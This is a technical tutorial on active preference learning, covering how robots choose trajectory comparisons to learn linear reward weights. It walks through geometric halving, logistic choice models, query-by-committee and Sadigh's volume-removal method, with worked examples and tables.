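# Active preference queries: choosing trajectory comparisons to learn linear reward weights

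## What one comparison says about linear reward weights

In active preference learning, a robot learns how a person wants a task done by showing them two ways of doing it and asking which is better. It uses the answer to help choose the next pair. The usual reasons for asking people to compare come from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). People often cannot demonstrate what they want, for example when the robot is an arm with many joints, and they struggle to put a number on how good a movement was, but they find it easier to pick the better of two. However, each answer carries little information. A demonstration supplies an action for every state the robot passes through, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, while a comparison supplies a single verdict on two whole movements. Much of the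 research therefore concerns which pair to show next, which depends on what an answer would imply.

A trajectory is the sequence of states a robot passes through and the actions it takes during one attempt at a task. Features are numbers that summarise a trajectory, collected in a vector φ. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. It uses four features: the horizontal distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to a person, and how upright the cup is. The robot computes each feature at every step and adds up the values along the trajectory. For the delivery robot in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the features are the length of the path and the kinds of ground it crosses.

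The reward of a trajectory is then a weighted sum of its features:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The robot knows the features and has to learn their weights w. This setup restricts the rewards it can learn, and comparisons cannot recover anything the features leave out. In *APReL*, a software library for these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) describe the restriction as a common assumption that keeps the calculations manageable. The designer can loosen it by choosing features that are nonlinear. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) had people teach a simulated robot where a cup belongs beside a plate. A reward linear in the cup's two coordinates could only favor placing the cup as far as possible in some direction. They added a third feature, minus the squared distance from the plate, so that the weighted sum can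 peak at one particular spot. With three features each for a fork, a knife and a cup, the robot has nine weights to learn.

### From a preference to a cut

Suppose a person sees trajectories A and B and prefers A. If answers always follow the reward, then w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), and subtracting one side from the other gives

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write ψ for the difference in the bracket. A preference for A means w·ψ > 0, and a preference for B means w·ψ < 0. Two pairs of trajectories that look nothing alike are therefore the same comparison for learning w if they have the same feature difference.

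For a fixed ψ, the weights w that satisfy w·ψ = 0 form a hyperplane perpendicular to ψ (a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three). A has the higher reward for weights on one side, and B for weights on the other. This hyperplane is the cut, and the answer determines which side to keep. Every cut passes through the origin because the equation has no constant term. A fixed bonus, such as one for finishing the task, would add the same amount to both rewards and cancel in the subtraction.

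Comparisons can therefore reveal only the direction of w. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the sign of w·ψ for any ψ, so someone with weights (3, 4) gives the same answers as someone with weights (0.6, 0.8). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that even unlimited error-free comparisons cannot distinguish a reward function from a positive multiple of itself.

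Researchers therefore fix the scale by one of two conventions. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) places w on the unit sphere, which leaves n − 1 degrees of freedom for n features, and Mirenzi and Admoni do the same. Bıyık and Sadigh allow any w inside the unit ball, ‖w‖ ≤ 1. So do Tung and colleagues, who give uniqueness as the reason, but the ball does not fully ensure uniqueness because w and half of w both lie inside it. The difference between the conventions is harmless as long as answers are free of error.

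The consistent region is the set of weights that agree with every answer so far. Each answer restricts the weights to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so the region is the intersection of these half-spaces, a convex cone with its tip at the origin. Any blend of two sets of weights in the region is also in the region.

### Three answers in two dimensions

In this example, the coffee-carrying arm has just two features, distance from the laptop and uprightness of the cup, each in some suitable unit. The person's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 at an angle of 53.1° from the first axis. The robot starts with any direction in the full 360° possible and asks three questions. The person prefers A each time.

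| ψ | True w·ψ | What preferring A implies | Directions left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | w₁ + w₂ > 0 | −45° to 135° | 180° |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | w₂ > w₁ | 45° to 135° | 90° |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | w₂ < 2w₁ | 45° to 63.4° | 18.4° |

In the first comparison, A is better on both counts because it is one unit further from the laptop and one unit more upright. In the second, A is one unit closer to the laptop but one unit more upright. The person prefers A, so a unit of uprightness counts for more than a unit of distance. In the third, A is two units further away but one unit less upright, and the person still prefers it, so a unit of uprightness counts for less than two units of distance. Together, the second and third answers show that w₂/w₁ lies between 1 and 2. The true ratio is 1.33.

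The first answer is redundant. If w₂ is greater than w₁ but less than 2w₁, both weights must be positive, so their sum is too. A robot that asked only the last two questions would be left with the same 18.4° range of possible weight directions.

### Noisy answers

This method fails if the person answers even one comparison wrongly. A mistake is most likely on the second comparison, because the two rewards differ by only 0.2. If the person says B there by mistake, the robot keeps the directions from −45° to 45° and discards the true one. The third answer is correct but removes nothing, since every direction in that range already favours A. The robot ends with a 90° region that excludes the true direction, and the answers contain no contradiction that would reveal the error.

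The standard repair is a choice model, an assumed probability of each answer given the weights. Nearly everyone in this field uses the logistic one (also known as the Bradley-Terry or softmax model):

P(person prefers A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When two trajectories have equal reward, w·ψ = 0 and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. As the difference in reward grows, the probabilities move toward 0 and 1. For the true weights and ψ = (−1, 1), the reward difference is 0.2, so the expected answer, A, has a probability of only 0.55.

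If ψ = (−10, 10) instead, the cut is the same line, and an error-free answer would again imply only that w₂ > w₁. But the reward difference is now 2, so the expected answer has probability 0.88. The cut's position depends on the direction of ψ, and a longer ψ makes the cut sharper.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into learning. The robot starts from a prior distribution p(w), often uniform over the unit ball, and multiplies it by the probability of each answer it receives:

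p(w | answers) ∝ p(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. Multiplying assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the pair shown, not on the person's earlier answers. Weights on the wrong side of a cut lose probability but are never ruled out, and later answers can raise their probability again.

How much they lose depends on the length of ψ. One candidate is the mirror image of the true weights, (0.8, 0.6), which values distance more than uprightness. An answer of A to the comparison (−1, 1) multiplies the odds of the true weights over this candidate by 1.22, while the same answer to (−10, 10) multiplies them by 7.4. Ten answers of A in a row to the shorter comparison would shift the odds as much as one to the longer.

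The limit on w now matters too. Inside the unit ball, w·ψ can't exceed the length of ψ, so for ψ = (−1, 1) no allowed weights give either answer a probability above 0.80. The weights (0.3, 0.4) favour the same trajectories as (0.6, 0.8), but they now describe a less decisive person, who picks A with probability 0.52 instead of 0.55. Many papers also multiply w·ψ by a rationality factor β, which is larger for more reliable people. Since β, the length of w and the length of ψ enter only as a product, multiplying every feature by ten while keeping β and w fixed assumes a much more reliable person. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β. Setting one to zero represents a person who ignored that feature, so the answer carries no information about its weight.

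Noisy answers can provide information about the size of w that perfect answers can't. If the person answered the comparison (−1, 1) thousands of times and chose A in 55% of cases, the robot could work backwards through the logistic formula to w·ψ = 0.2, which constrains the size of w as well as its direction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* establishes this in general for comparisons between fragments of trajectories, but warns that the result depends heavily on unlimited data and on exactly this form of noise. A person who answers a few dozen questions provides limited data, and their mistakes may follow some other pattern, so in practice the aim should be to learn the direction of w.

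### Alignment and the one-bit limit

Researchers test how closely the robot's learned weights match the true ones in simulations, where they know the true weights. They measure the match by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. Alignment is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Bıyık and Sadigh use the posterior mean as the learned weights.

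Scoring only the mean direction can overstate what the robot has learned. In the error-free example, with every remaining direction equally probable, the mean direction after the first answer is 45°. That is only 8.1° from the truth, so the alignment is already 0.99, although half the circle is still possible. The second answer halves the remaining range but moves the mean to 90°, and the alignment drops to 0.80. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore prefer to average the cosine over the whole posterior, so that remaining uncertainty lowers the score. Their version gives 0.63 after the first answer, 0.72 after the second and 0.996 after the third, which reflects the robot's knowledge more fairly. Both versions measure weights, not behaviour. Quite different weights can lead to nearly the same best path, as *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) stresses, and some later work instead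 measures success by regret, the reward lost by acting on the learned weights.

Progress is slow however one scores it, because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit on average. Mirenzi and Admoni explain this limit for error-free answers. Suppose a fraction m of the consistent region favours A. If the robot considers every direction in the region equally likely, answer A has probability m and yields −log₂ m bits, while answer B has probability 1 − m and yields −log₂(1 − m) bits. The expected information is one bit only when m is one half, and it falls towards zero as m approaches 0 or 1.

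The third question in the example was lopsided. Of the 90° then remaining, only 18.4° favoured A. The person did say A, and the robot gained 2.3 bits, but that was luck. Before the answer came, the robot could expect only 0.73 bits, because the likelier outcome would have left it with 71.6°. An even cut was available in ψ = (1, 0), a comparison between two equally upright trajectories at different distances from the laptop. It would have left 45° whichever way the answer went. (Someone who already knew the true weights could pick lopsided comparisons on purpose and beat one bit every time. A robot trying to learn them cannot.)

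Choosing questions at random works much less well. Once the region has shrunk to 18.4°, a line through the origin at a random angle crosses it only about one time in ten. Otherwise, all the remaining candidates agree on the answer, and the person's effort is wasted. This happens more often as the robot learns, because a random line is less likely to cross a smaller region. The number of answers needed also grows at least in proportion to the number of features, even when the robot cuts the region in half every time.

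Noise further reduces the information in each answer. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights down to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are equally likely. A noiseless answer to ψ = (−1, 1) would tell them apart, but under the logistic model an answer provides only 0.007 bits on average, compared with 0.47 bits for ψ = (−10, 10). A good comparison therefore has to split the remaining plausible weights roughly in half and have a feature difference large enough for the person to tell which trajectory they prefer. The robot may not be able to find a comparison that does both, because ψ has to come from two trajectories it can carry out. For example, a delivery robot cannot ask about grass versus gravel on a map that has no gravel, which is why Tung and colleagues let their robot ask about an imagined map.

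## Halving a set of hypotheses before robot trajectories (1960 to 2016)

The idea of asking the question that halves the remaining possibilities is older than its use on robots. Much of the theory comes from classification, where a program learns to sort items into two classes and can ask a person for the class of any item it chooses. In the simplest version, an item is a list of numbers x, and its class is the sign of w·x for some unknown weights w. If x is replaced by a feature difference ψ, this becomes the problem of learning reward weights from error-free comparisons, so results about one problem apply to the other when their assumptions hold there too.

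### A count for four features

Suppose a reward has four features, and the goal is to shrink the consistent region to the size of the patch of directions within 10° of the true one. In four dimensions, the directions within an angle θ (in radians) of a given direction fill a fraction (2θ − sin 2θ)/2π of the sphere. At 10° that is 0.11%, or one part in 892.

Nine comparisons can't guarantee this. Nine answers have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, and each leaves the robot with one region of the sphere. Together the regions cover the sphere, so at least one fills at least 1/512 of it, which is too large. The robot needs at least 892 possible outcomes and therefore ten comparisons, which allow 1,024. This is the one-bit limit again (log₂ 892 is 9.8), and it applies to every selection rule.

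Ten queries would be enough if the robot could cut the region exactly in half each time. Finding the exact half requires computing volumes, and *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) points out that computing the exact volume of a convex region is intractable. The centroid, the average of the points in the region, is easier to estimate because the robot can average a random sample of points.

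Grünbaum's *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* (1960) proved that any hyperplane through the centroid of a convex body in n dimensions leaves at least (n/(n+1))ⁿ of the volume on each side. This bound is 4/9 in the plane and 0.41 in four dimensions, and it decreases towards 1/e, about 0.37, as n grows. The worst case is a cone cut parallel to its base. A cone's centroid lies n/(n+1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the piece containing the tip is a copy of the whole cone scaled by that factor, with (n/(n+1))ⁿ of its volume. The proof reshapes an arbitrary body into such a cone, keeping the volume on each side of the cut, and shows that no body can be cut less evenly through its centroid.

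The consistent region is a convex cone, and the part of it inside the unit ball is a convex body, so the theorem applies. A centroid cut leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the region. Fourteen such cuts leave at most 0.16% of the sphere and fifteen leave at most 0.10%, so fifteen are enough. (The sharper four-dimensional figure, 59%, brings the guarantee down to thirteen.)

| Features | Share of directions within 10° | Fewest comparisons that could guarantee this size | Centroid cuts that do guarantee it |
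|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 18 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 892 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.4 million | 21 | 31 |
| 16 | 1 in 2.5 trillion | 42 | 63 |

Both counts grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. Each extra feature makes the 10° patch about six times smaller relative to the sphere, which adds about 2.6 comparisons to the minimum and 3.9 to the centroid guarantee. With four features, shrinking the patch from 10° to 5° adds three comparisons to the minimum.

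These counts depend only on the size of the region, regardless of its shape. Two nearly parallel cuts can enclose a sliver 0.4° wide that also fills 0.11% of the sphere but contains directions almost 180° apart. Fifteen centroid cuts therefore don't guarantee that every remaining direction is within 10° of the true one.

### Rules that look for an even cut

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, avoids measuring volumes. The learner draws two sets of weights at random from the consistent region and considers a randomly generated question. If the two sets give different answers, the learner asks the person; otherwise it moves on to another question. When a fraction m of the region gives one answer, two random draws differ with probability 2m(1 − m). That is 0.5 for an even split but only 0.02 when m is 1%, so most of the questions the person is asked split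 the region fairly evenly. Freund and colleagues proved in 1997 that, for linear classifiers and suitably random questions, prediction error falls exponentially with the number of questions asked.

Drawing random weights from a region with many flat sides is the hard part. *Query by committee made real* draws them with a random walk called hit and run, which repeatedly picks a random line through the current point and jumps to a random point on the part of that line inside the region. On an artificial problem and on classifying faces as male or female, the method learned faster than a support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the consistent weights with the widest margin around the boundary.

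*Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification* (Tong and Koller, 2001) adapts halving to support vector machines. It argues that a learner that always halves the area of the consistent region on the unit sphere achieves the smallest worst-case expected area after any given number of questions. An uneven cut has a larger side, and in the worst case that side always remains. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval* (Tong and Chang, 2001) restates the argument. The argument doesn't provide a way to find a halving question or guarantee that one exists among the items available.

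Tong and Koller therefore use shortcuts. The simplest uses the weights of a support vector machine, which lie at the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the consistent region. The learner asks about the item whose cut passes closest to that centre, the one with the smallest |w·x|. Tong and Chang note that this reasoning requires all items to have the same length. Feature differences vary in length, and a short ψ makes |w·ψ| small wherever its cut lies, so the rule would tend to pick almost identical pairs if applied directly to trajectories. Even with equal lengths, the centre of the largest sphere can be far from the middle of a long region. Gonen and colleagues observe that none of Tong and Koller's shortcuts provably follows the halving rule.

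Market researchers used similar geometry to learn how much customers care about each attribute of a product. Toubia, Hauser and Simester published a polyhedral method in 2004 in which each choice between products cuts a polyhedron of possible weights. The method approximates the polyhedron with an ellipsoid and looks for questions that cut across its longest axes near the centre. This directly addresses slivers, the long, thin regions that cuts can leave, by shortening the region where it is longest, but the method doesn't guarantee how many questions it will need.

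### Counting hypotheses instead of volume

Generalized binary search works on a finite list of N hypotheses. At each step it chooses the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly between "yes" and "no", then removes those that predicted the wrong answer. There may be no even split. For example, if each hypothesis predicts "yes" only inside its own interval and the intervals don't overlap, each question may remove just one hypothesis, and no method is faster than checking them one by one.

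Halving works much better for linear classifiers. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proved that a learner that can ask about any point in space needs at most about 1.71 log₂ N questions. For 1,000 hypotheses, that means no more than 18, compared with a minimum of 10. The argument is easiest to see with comparisons, where swapping the two trajectories turns ψ into −ψ and reverses each hypothesis's predicted answer. A majority for one answer therefore becomes a majority for the other. If the robot could rotate ψ gradually to −ψ, the predictions would flip one at a time, and at some point they would be split almost evenly. The split may not be exactly even, because with three hypotheses left, the best question may remove only one. This case accounts for the factor of 1.71.

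Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, applied the same geometry to ranking. They place n objects at known positions in d dimensions and assume the person prefers whichever object is closer to an unknown ideal point. Linear rewards are a special case. The person's choice between two objects shows which side of the hyperplane midway between them contains the ideal point. These hyperplanes divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. The number of cells grows like n²ᵈ, so identifying the right one takes at least about 2d log₂ n comparisons.

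Their algorithm goes through the objects in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers leave its result open. It doesn't try to halve the set of remaining hypotheses. When every possible ranking is equally likely, ranking n objects in d dimensions takes, on average, at most a constant multiple of d log n comparisons. If the comparisons are chosen at random, they have to include almost all of the n(n−1)/2 pairs. In simulations with 100 objects and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never requested more than twice the theoretical minimum. Skipping comparisons with known results therefore brought most of the benefit in those simulations, and a perfect halving rule could have reduced the number of comparisons by at most another half.

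### The first comparison learners for robots and control

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is aimed at swarm robots, for which an expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. The learner sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the share of time it spends in each one. A trajectory's value is a weighted sum of those shares. At each step the expert compares one new trajectory with the best so far, which splits the region of weights consistent with earlier answers in two.

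Although the authors explain their rule by analogy with halving, they choose the new trajectory for another purpose. Their score is the expected value of whichever trajectory wins:

E[max(w·φ(new), w·φ(best))]

If half of the consistent weights favour one candidate by 1 unit and a fifth favour another by 10 units, the first would add 0.5 to the expected value and the second would add 2. APRIL therefore shows the second, although the answer carries only 0.72 bits of information instead of 1. This makes sense because Akrour and colleagues want a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and treat accurate weights as a means to it. Minimax regret, another approach from preference elicitation, minimises the worst-case loss instead of raising the average value.

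They tested APRIL with a simulated expert on two standard problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill, and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 comparisons, it caught up on both problems with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Fifteen comparisons is few for policies with 37 and 397 parameters, but the learner only had to find a policy that worked. In a separate test on artificial data, the advantage of APRIL's selection rule over random choice shrank as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

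Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, kept a posterior over policies instead of rewards. Their expert sees two short trajectories from the same starting state and picks the one closer to what the target policy would do. They gave two rules for choosing these comparisons. The first, adapted from query by committee, draws two policies from the posterior, runs both, and selects the resulting pair of trajectories if they differ enough. The second generates many candidate comparisons and picks the one whose answer should change the posterior most. It is related to the later information-gain rules, and usually performs slightly better than the first rule but takes about ten times as much computation.

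Careful choice helped more in some tasks than in others. In the hill-climbing task, it took more than 500 random comparisons to match 50 chosen by the second rule. Many policies in that task behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart. Careful choice also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. In two other tasks, a swinging two-link robot and a bicycle, the chosen comparisons were only slightly better than random ones. Random choice needed just 25 comparisons to learn the robot task, which left little room for improvement. In these experiments too, a program played the expert.

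### What trajectories change

The counts for four features assume that the robot can ask about any cut. In practice, it often chooses from a query pool, a finite set of candidate comparisons sampled in advance. Limiting the size of ψ does not increase the error-free count. Nowak's bound for cuts through the origin still holds when every question must come from a box centred on zero. Gaps in the available directions are more serious, because the pool may then lack a comparison that splits the remaining hypotheses almost evenly.

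With three or more features, there are pools for which no selection rule can reduce the number of questions in the worst case. Suppose a pool contains 100 comparisons, and the person's weights may favour A in all of them or in all but one. If every answer is A, the robot has to ask all 100 to be sure there is no exception. Gonen and colleagues describe pools with this structure and show that they can exist even when the margin between the two answers is wide.

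Guarantees for finite pools of questions compare a learner with the best possible learner on the same pool. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) showed that always asking the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly keeps the average number of questions within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable. Golovin and Krause later derived guarantees of this kind from a general property, adaptive submodularity. The person may still have to spend a long time answering if even the best learner needs many questions.

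Nowak allows for wrong answers by reweighting the hypotheses after each answer instead of deleting them. If 10% of answers are wrong, a version of this method identifies the right one of 1,000 hypotheses with 95% confidence within 100 questions, compared with 18 questions when there are no errors. The proof assumes that errors are independent, even when the learner repeats a question, and that the error rate stays below a fixed limit that is itself less than one half.

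A single person may break the first assumption by giving the same wrong answer every time. Jamieson and Nowak call these persistent errors. To check whether object i ranks above object j, they compare each with other objects that may rank between them and take a vote. They tested this on human judgements of similarity between 100 audio signals, which they placed on a two-dimensional map. The algorithm used about 15% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs, compared with 23% for the map itself. Most of the error therefore came from the map, not from asking fewer questions.

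The second assumption fails under the logistic choice model. As the consistent region shrinks around the true weights, a cut that halves it passes closer to them. For a ψ of fixed length, the person's answer therefore approaches a coin toss, so halving leads the robot towards the comparisons that people find hardest.

Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, made those hard comparisons useful by adding a third answer, "about equal". This answer favours weights in a thin slab around the cutting hyperplane, where |w·ψ| is below some threshold. The robot learns almost nothing from a forced choice between nearly equal options, but an "about equal" answer can place the weights close to this known hyperplane. People differ in how small a difference they can notice, so Holladay and colleagues pair each candidate cost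 function with several possible thresholds. Their selection rule chooses questions to separate different cost functions rather than to find the threshold.

In Holladay and colleagues' user study, this method needed fewer questions than methods that forced a choice, with nearly the same accuracy. Participants said which of two lines was longer, a task that has a known right answer but is much simpler than comparing two robot motions.

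## Volume removal for robot trajectories (2017)

Gaps in a query pool are hard to avoid for robots, because even a pair of short car trajectories depends on dozens of numbers. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the robot construct each comparison from scratch by searching over the motions it could carry out. They chose the comparison using a rule they called volume removal. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's doctoral dissertation (2017), describes the method at length.

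The application is driving. An automated car has to learn how a person would like it to drive, which may differ from how that person drives. Each comparison takes place in a scenario, which fixes where two cars start and everything the second car does. The person sees two ways for the first car to drive through the scenario and picks one. The robot chooses the scenario as well as the two responses, so it can ask about situations that rarely turn up in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. (Demonstrating a response to such a situation would take a simulator, since the robot cannot arrange real traffic to order.)

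The robot starts with a uniform distribution over the unit ball of weights and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of weights from the current distribution.
2. Search for the scenario and the pair of trajectories that score highest on this sample.
3. Show the person both trajectories and record which one they prefer.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

### Updating and sampling the weights

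To update the distribution, the robot multiplies the density at each w by a factor that depends on the answer. Under the logistic choice model this factor would be 1/(1 + exp(−I w·ψ)), where I is +1 if the person prefers A and −1 if they prefer B. The algorithm uses a simpler one:

f(w) = min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

Weights consistent with the answer keep all their density, and the others lose more of it the more reward they assign to the rejected trajectory over the chosen one. Weights that assign the rejected trajectory 0.5 more reward keep 61% of their density, and those that assign it 3 more keep 5%. After many answers, the density at w is proportional to exp(−s), where s is the total reward that the person's choices would have given up if w were correct. Where w is consistent with every answer, s is zero, so the density is flat in that region and falls away outside it.

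The simpler factor is 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|) times the logistic one. This ratio is 2 at the cut and only 1.05 where the rewards differ by 3, so the robot assigns somewhat too much probability to weights near the cut. The simpler factor also doesn't distinguish weights that barely predicted the answer from weights that predicted it confidently.

Sadigh uses the simpler factor because it speeds up sampling. Both factors are log-concave, meaning their logarithm never curves upwards. A product of log-concave functions is also log-concave, so the posterior never has separate peaks, however many answers the person gives. A sampler works best if it starts at the peak. Finding the peak of the logistic posterior takes a convex optimisation. With the simpler factor, w = 0 is always at the peak, because it gives every trajectory the same reward and so contradicts no answer.

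The sampler is a Metropolis random walk. At each iteration it proposes a random step. If the density is higher at the new point, it moves there. If the density is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. In the long run, it visits each part of the ball in proportion to the density there. Because the walk uses only ratios, the robot doesn't have to rescale the density to integrate to one.

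The size and direction of the proposed steps matter a lot once the answers have limited the plausible weights to a narrow region. Large steps usually land outside it, and small ones take a long time to cross it. Haario, Saksman and Tamminen (2001) solved this in *An adaptive Metropolis algorithm* by fitting the distribution of proposed steps to all the points visited so far. Each step then depends on the whole history of the walk, so the usual proof that the method works no longer applies, but they proved that it still samples correctly in the long run. Sadigh's robot uses this adaptive version. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 samples in their later experiments.

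### Scoring a comparison

For each possible answer, the robot calculates the share of density that the update would remove, averaged over the sampled weights. The score of the comparison is the smaller of the two shares:

score(ψ) = min( E[1 − f(w)] if the answer is A, E[1 − f(w)] if the answer is B )

The coffee-carrying arm has two features, distance from the laptop and uprightness. Suppose the algorithm has sampled only four weight vectors: (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0). Four candidate comparisons would score as follows.

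| ψ | Removed if A | Removed if B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| (−2, 2) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (−20, 20) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All four vectors favour A in the first comparison, so the expected answer, A, would remove nothing. In the second, three vectors favour A and one favours B. The last two comparisons split the vectors two against two at the same boundary, but the one with the longer ψ removes nearly all the density on the side that disagrees with the answer.

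"Volume" here means the total of the unnormalised density, which starts at 1 and falls with each answer. If the robot rescaled the density after every update, the total would always be 1 and would not reflect how much each answer removed. The geometric volume of the possible weights stays the same because the robot never excludes any part of the ball.

With the logistic factor, volume has another meaning. The volume left after a series of answers equals the probability that the robot, before asking anything, would have assigned to that exact series. Answer A therefore removes a share equal to the probability of answer B, and the score becomes

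score(ψ) = min( P(A), P(B) )

This is at most one half, and any comparison whose answer the robot cannot predict at all reaches that maximum. Both (−2, 2) and (−20, 20) score 0.5 in the example, and so would two identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues note that later work found the optimisation ill-posed. In user studies for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), participants could not tell the options apart in several volume-removal comparisons. Merker and colleagues, among others, now choose comparisons by information gain.

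The score had a precedent in *Active Learning for Probabilistic Hypotheses Using the Maximum Gibbs Error Criterion* (2013), where Cuong, Lee and colleagues proposed asking the question that a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior is most likely to get wrong. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes this Gibbs error as the average share of prior probability that an answer removes. For two possible answers it equals 2P(A)P(B), which is also the chance of disagreement in query by committee. It ranks comparisons in the same order as min(P(A), P(B)), because both rise as the two probabilities become more equal. Sadigh and colleagues claimed novelty for asking about continuous trajectories of a moving system, not for the score.

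### Building the trajectories

The search adjusts the starting state, the controls of the second car, and two control sequences for the first car, one for each trajectory. If each car has two controls, steering and acceleration, the three sequences contain 30 numbers over five time steps. The robot computes the trajectories by running the cars' dynamics forward from the starting state, so it never proposes a motion that a car could not perform. Searching directly for the best feature difference ψ would involve only five numbers in the driving example, but there might be no pair of trajectories with that difference.

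Sampling the weights makes an efficient search possible. The posterior has no simple formula that the robot can differentiate, but an average over fixed samples is an ordinary function of ψ that it can. Because ψ depends on the features of the two trajectories, and the features depend on the starting state and the controls, the chain rule shows how the score changes with each control, such as steering slightly further left at the second time step.

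A quasi-Newton method uses these gradients to improve all the numbers together, estimating the curvature of the score as it goes. It finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one. The robot also has to repeat the sampling and the search before every question, while the person waits.

### How close greedy choice comes to the best strategy

The method greedily picks the comparison that removes the most volume immediately, without considering how it will combine with later ones. Planning several questions ahead might work better, but finding the optimal sequence is NP-hard. Sadigh instead proves a limit on how much worse the greedy choices can be than the optimal sequence.

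The proof relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain it with sensors that each cover part of an area. A new sensor adds less coverage when there are already many others, because its range overlaps with theirs. They extended the idea to decisions made one at a time, where each result is known before the next choice. For instance, if sensors can fail, the planner sees whether each one works before placing the next. Such a problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of any given choice never increases as results come in.

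Volume removal has this property under the logistic model. Let a be the volume that would remain after answer A to some comparison, and b the volume that would remain after answer B. The two add up to the current volume, because the probabilities of the two answers sum to one for every w. Answer A has probability a/(a + b) and removes b, while answer B has probability b/(a + b) and removes a. The expected removal is therefore

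2ab / (a + b)

This expression increases with both a and b. Every answer multiplies the density by numbers no greater than 1, so a and b cannot grow while the robot asks other questions. Postponing a comparison therefore never increases the volume it is expected to remove, even if the comparison later divides the weights more evenly. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a comparison removes 0.18 on average. If other answers first reduce a to 0.1, the comparison splits the weights evenly but removes only 0.1 on average, because less volume remains.

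To prove the guarantee, suppose the best possible strategy would remove a volume V on average with k questions, and the robot has removed less than V so far. Asking those k questions now would close the gap on average. Because of diminishing returns, at least one question available now must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy robot asks that question or a better one, so each question leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After l questions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ˡ V, which is less than e^(−l/k) V.

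Greedy choice therefore removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best strategy removes with the same number of questions. By Sadigh's theorem, the robot can remove a fraction 1 − ε of what the best strategy removes by asking at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. If the best strategy takes 10 questions, greedy choice removes at least 95% as much volume within 30 questions and 99% within 47. Golovin and Krause point out that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for every problem of this kind unless P = NP.

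For linear rewards, this general result is weaker than the geometric ones. With four features, at most fifteen centroid cuts shrink the consistent region to the size of a 10° patch. The greedy theorem guarantees the same average size only after 82 questions, if perfect halving is possible and answers are free of error. The bound is loose because it must also hold for sets of questions that contain few good cuts.

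A more basic limitation is that the theorem is about volume, and a robot can remove volume without learning much. Under the logistic model, if the robot gives each of the two possible answers a 50% chance, either answer halves the volume. Ten such answers leave 1/1,024 of it, whether the person had clear preferences or was guessing. Alignment can therefore stay low even as the volume shrinks.

Sadigh also states that no strict claim about convergence is possible for the algorithm as implemented. The theorem does not account for the error from replacing the posterior with a sample, or for the possibility that the search misses the best comparison. Even a perfect search might make little progress, because the trajectories that the cars can carry out may not provide a comparison that removes much volume. The theorem accounts for this only by measuring the algorithm against the best strategy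 limited to the same trajectories.

The theorem and the algorithm also use different updates. The proof assumes the logistic factor, for which the shares removed by the two answers sum to one. The shares for the algorithm's simpler factor do not sum to one (the total is 0.58 for ψ = (−2, 2) in the table), so the proof's step from the smaller share to the expected removal no longer follows. When Bıyık and Sadigh restated the theorem in 2018, they added the use of the simpler factor to the list of errors not covered by the theorem.

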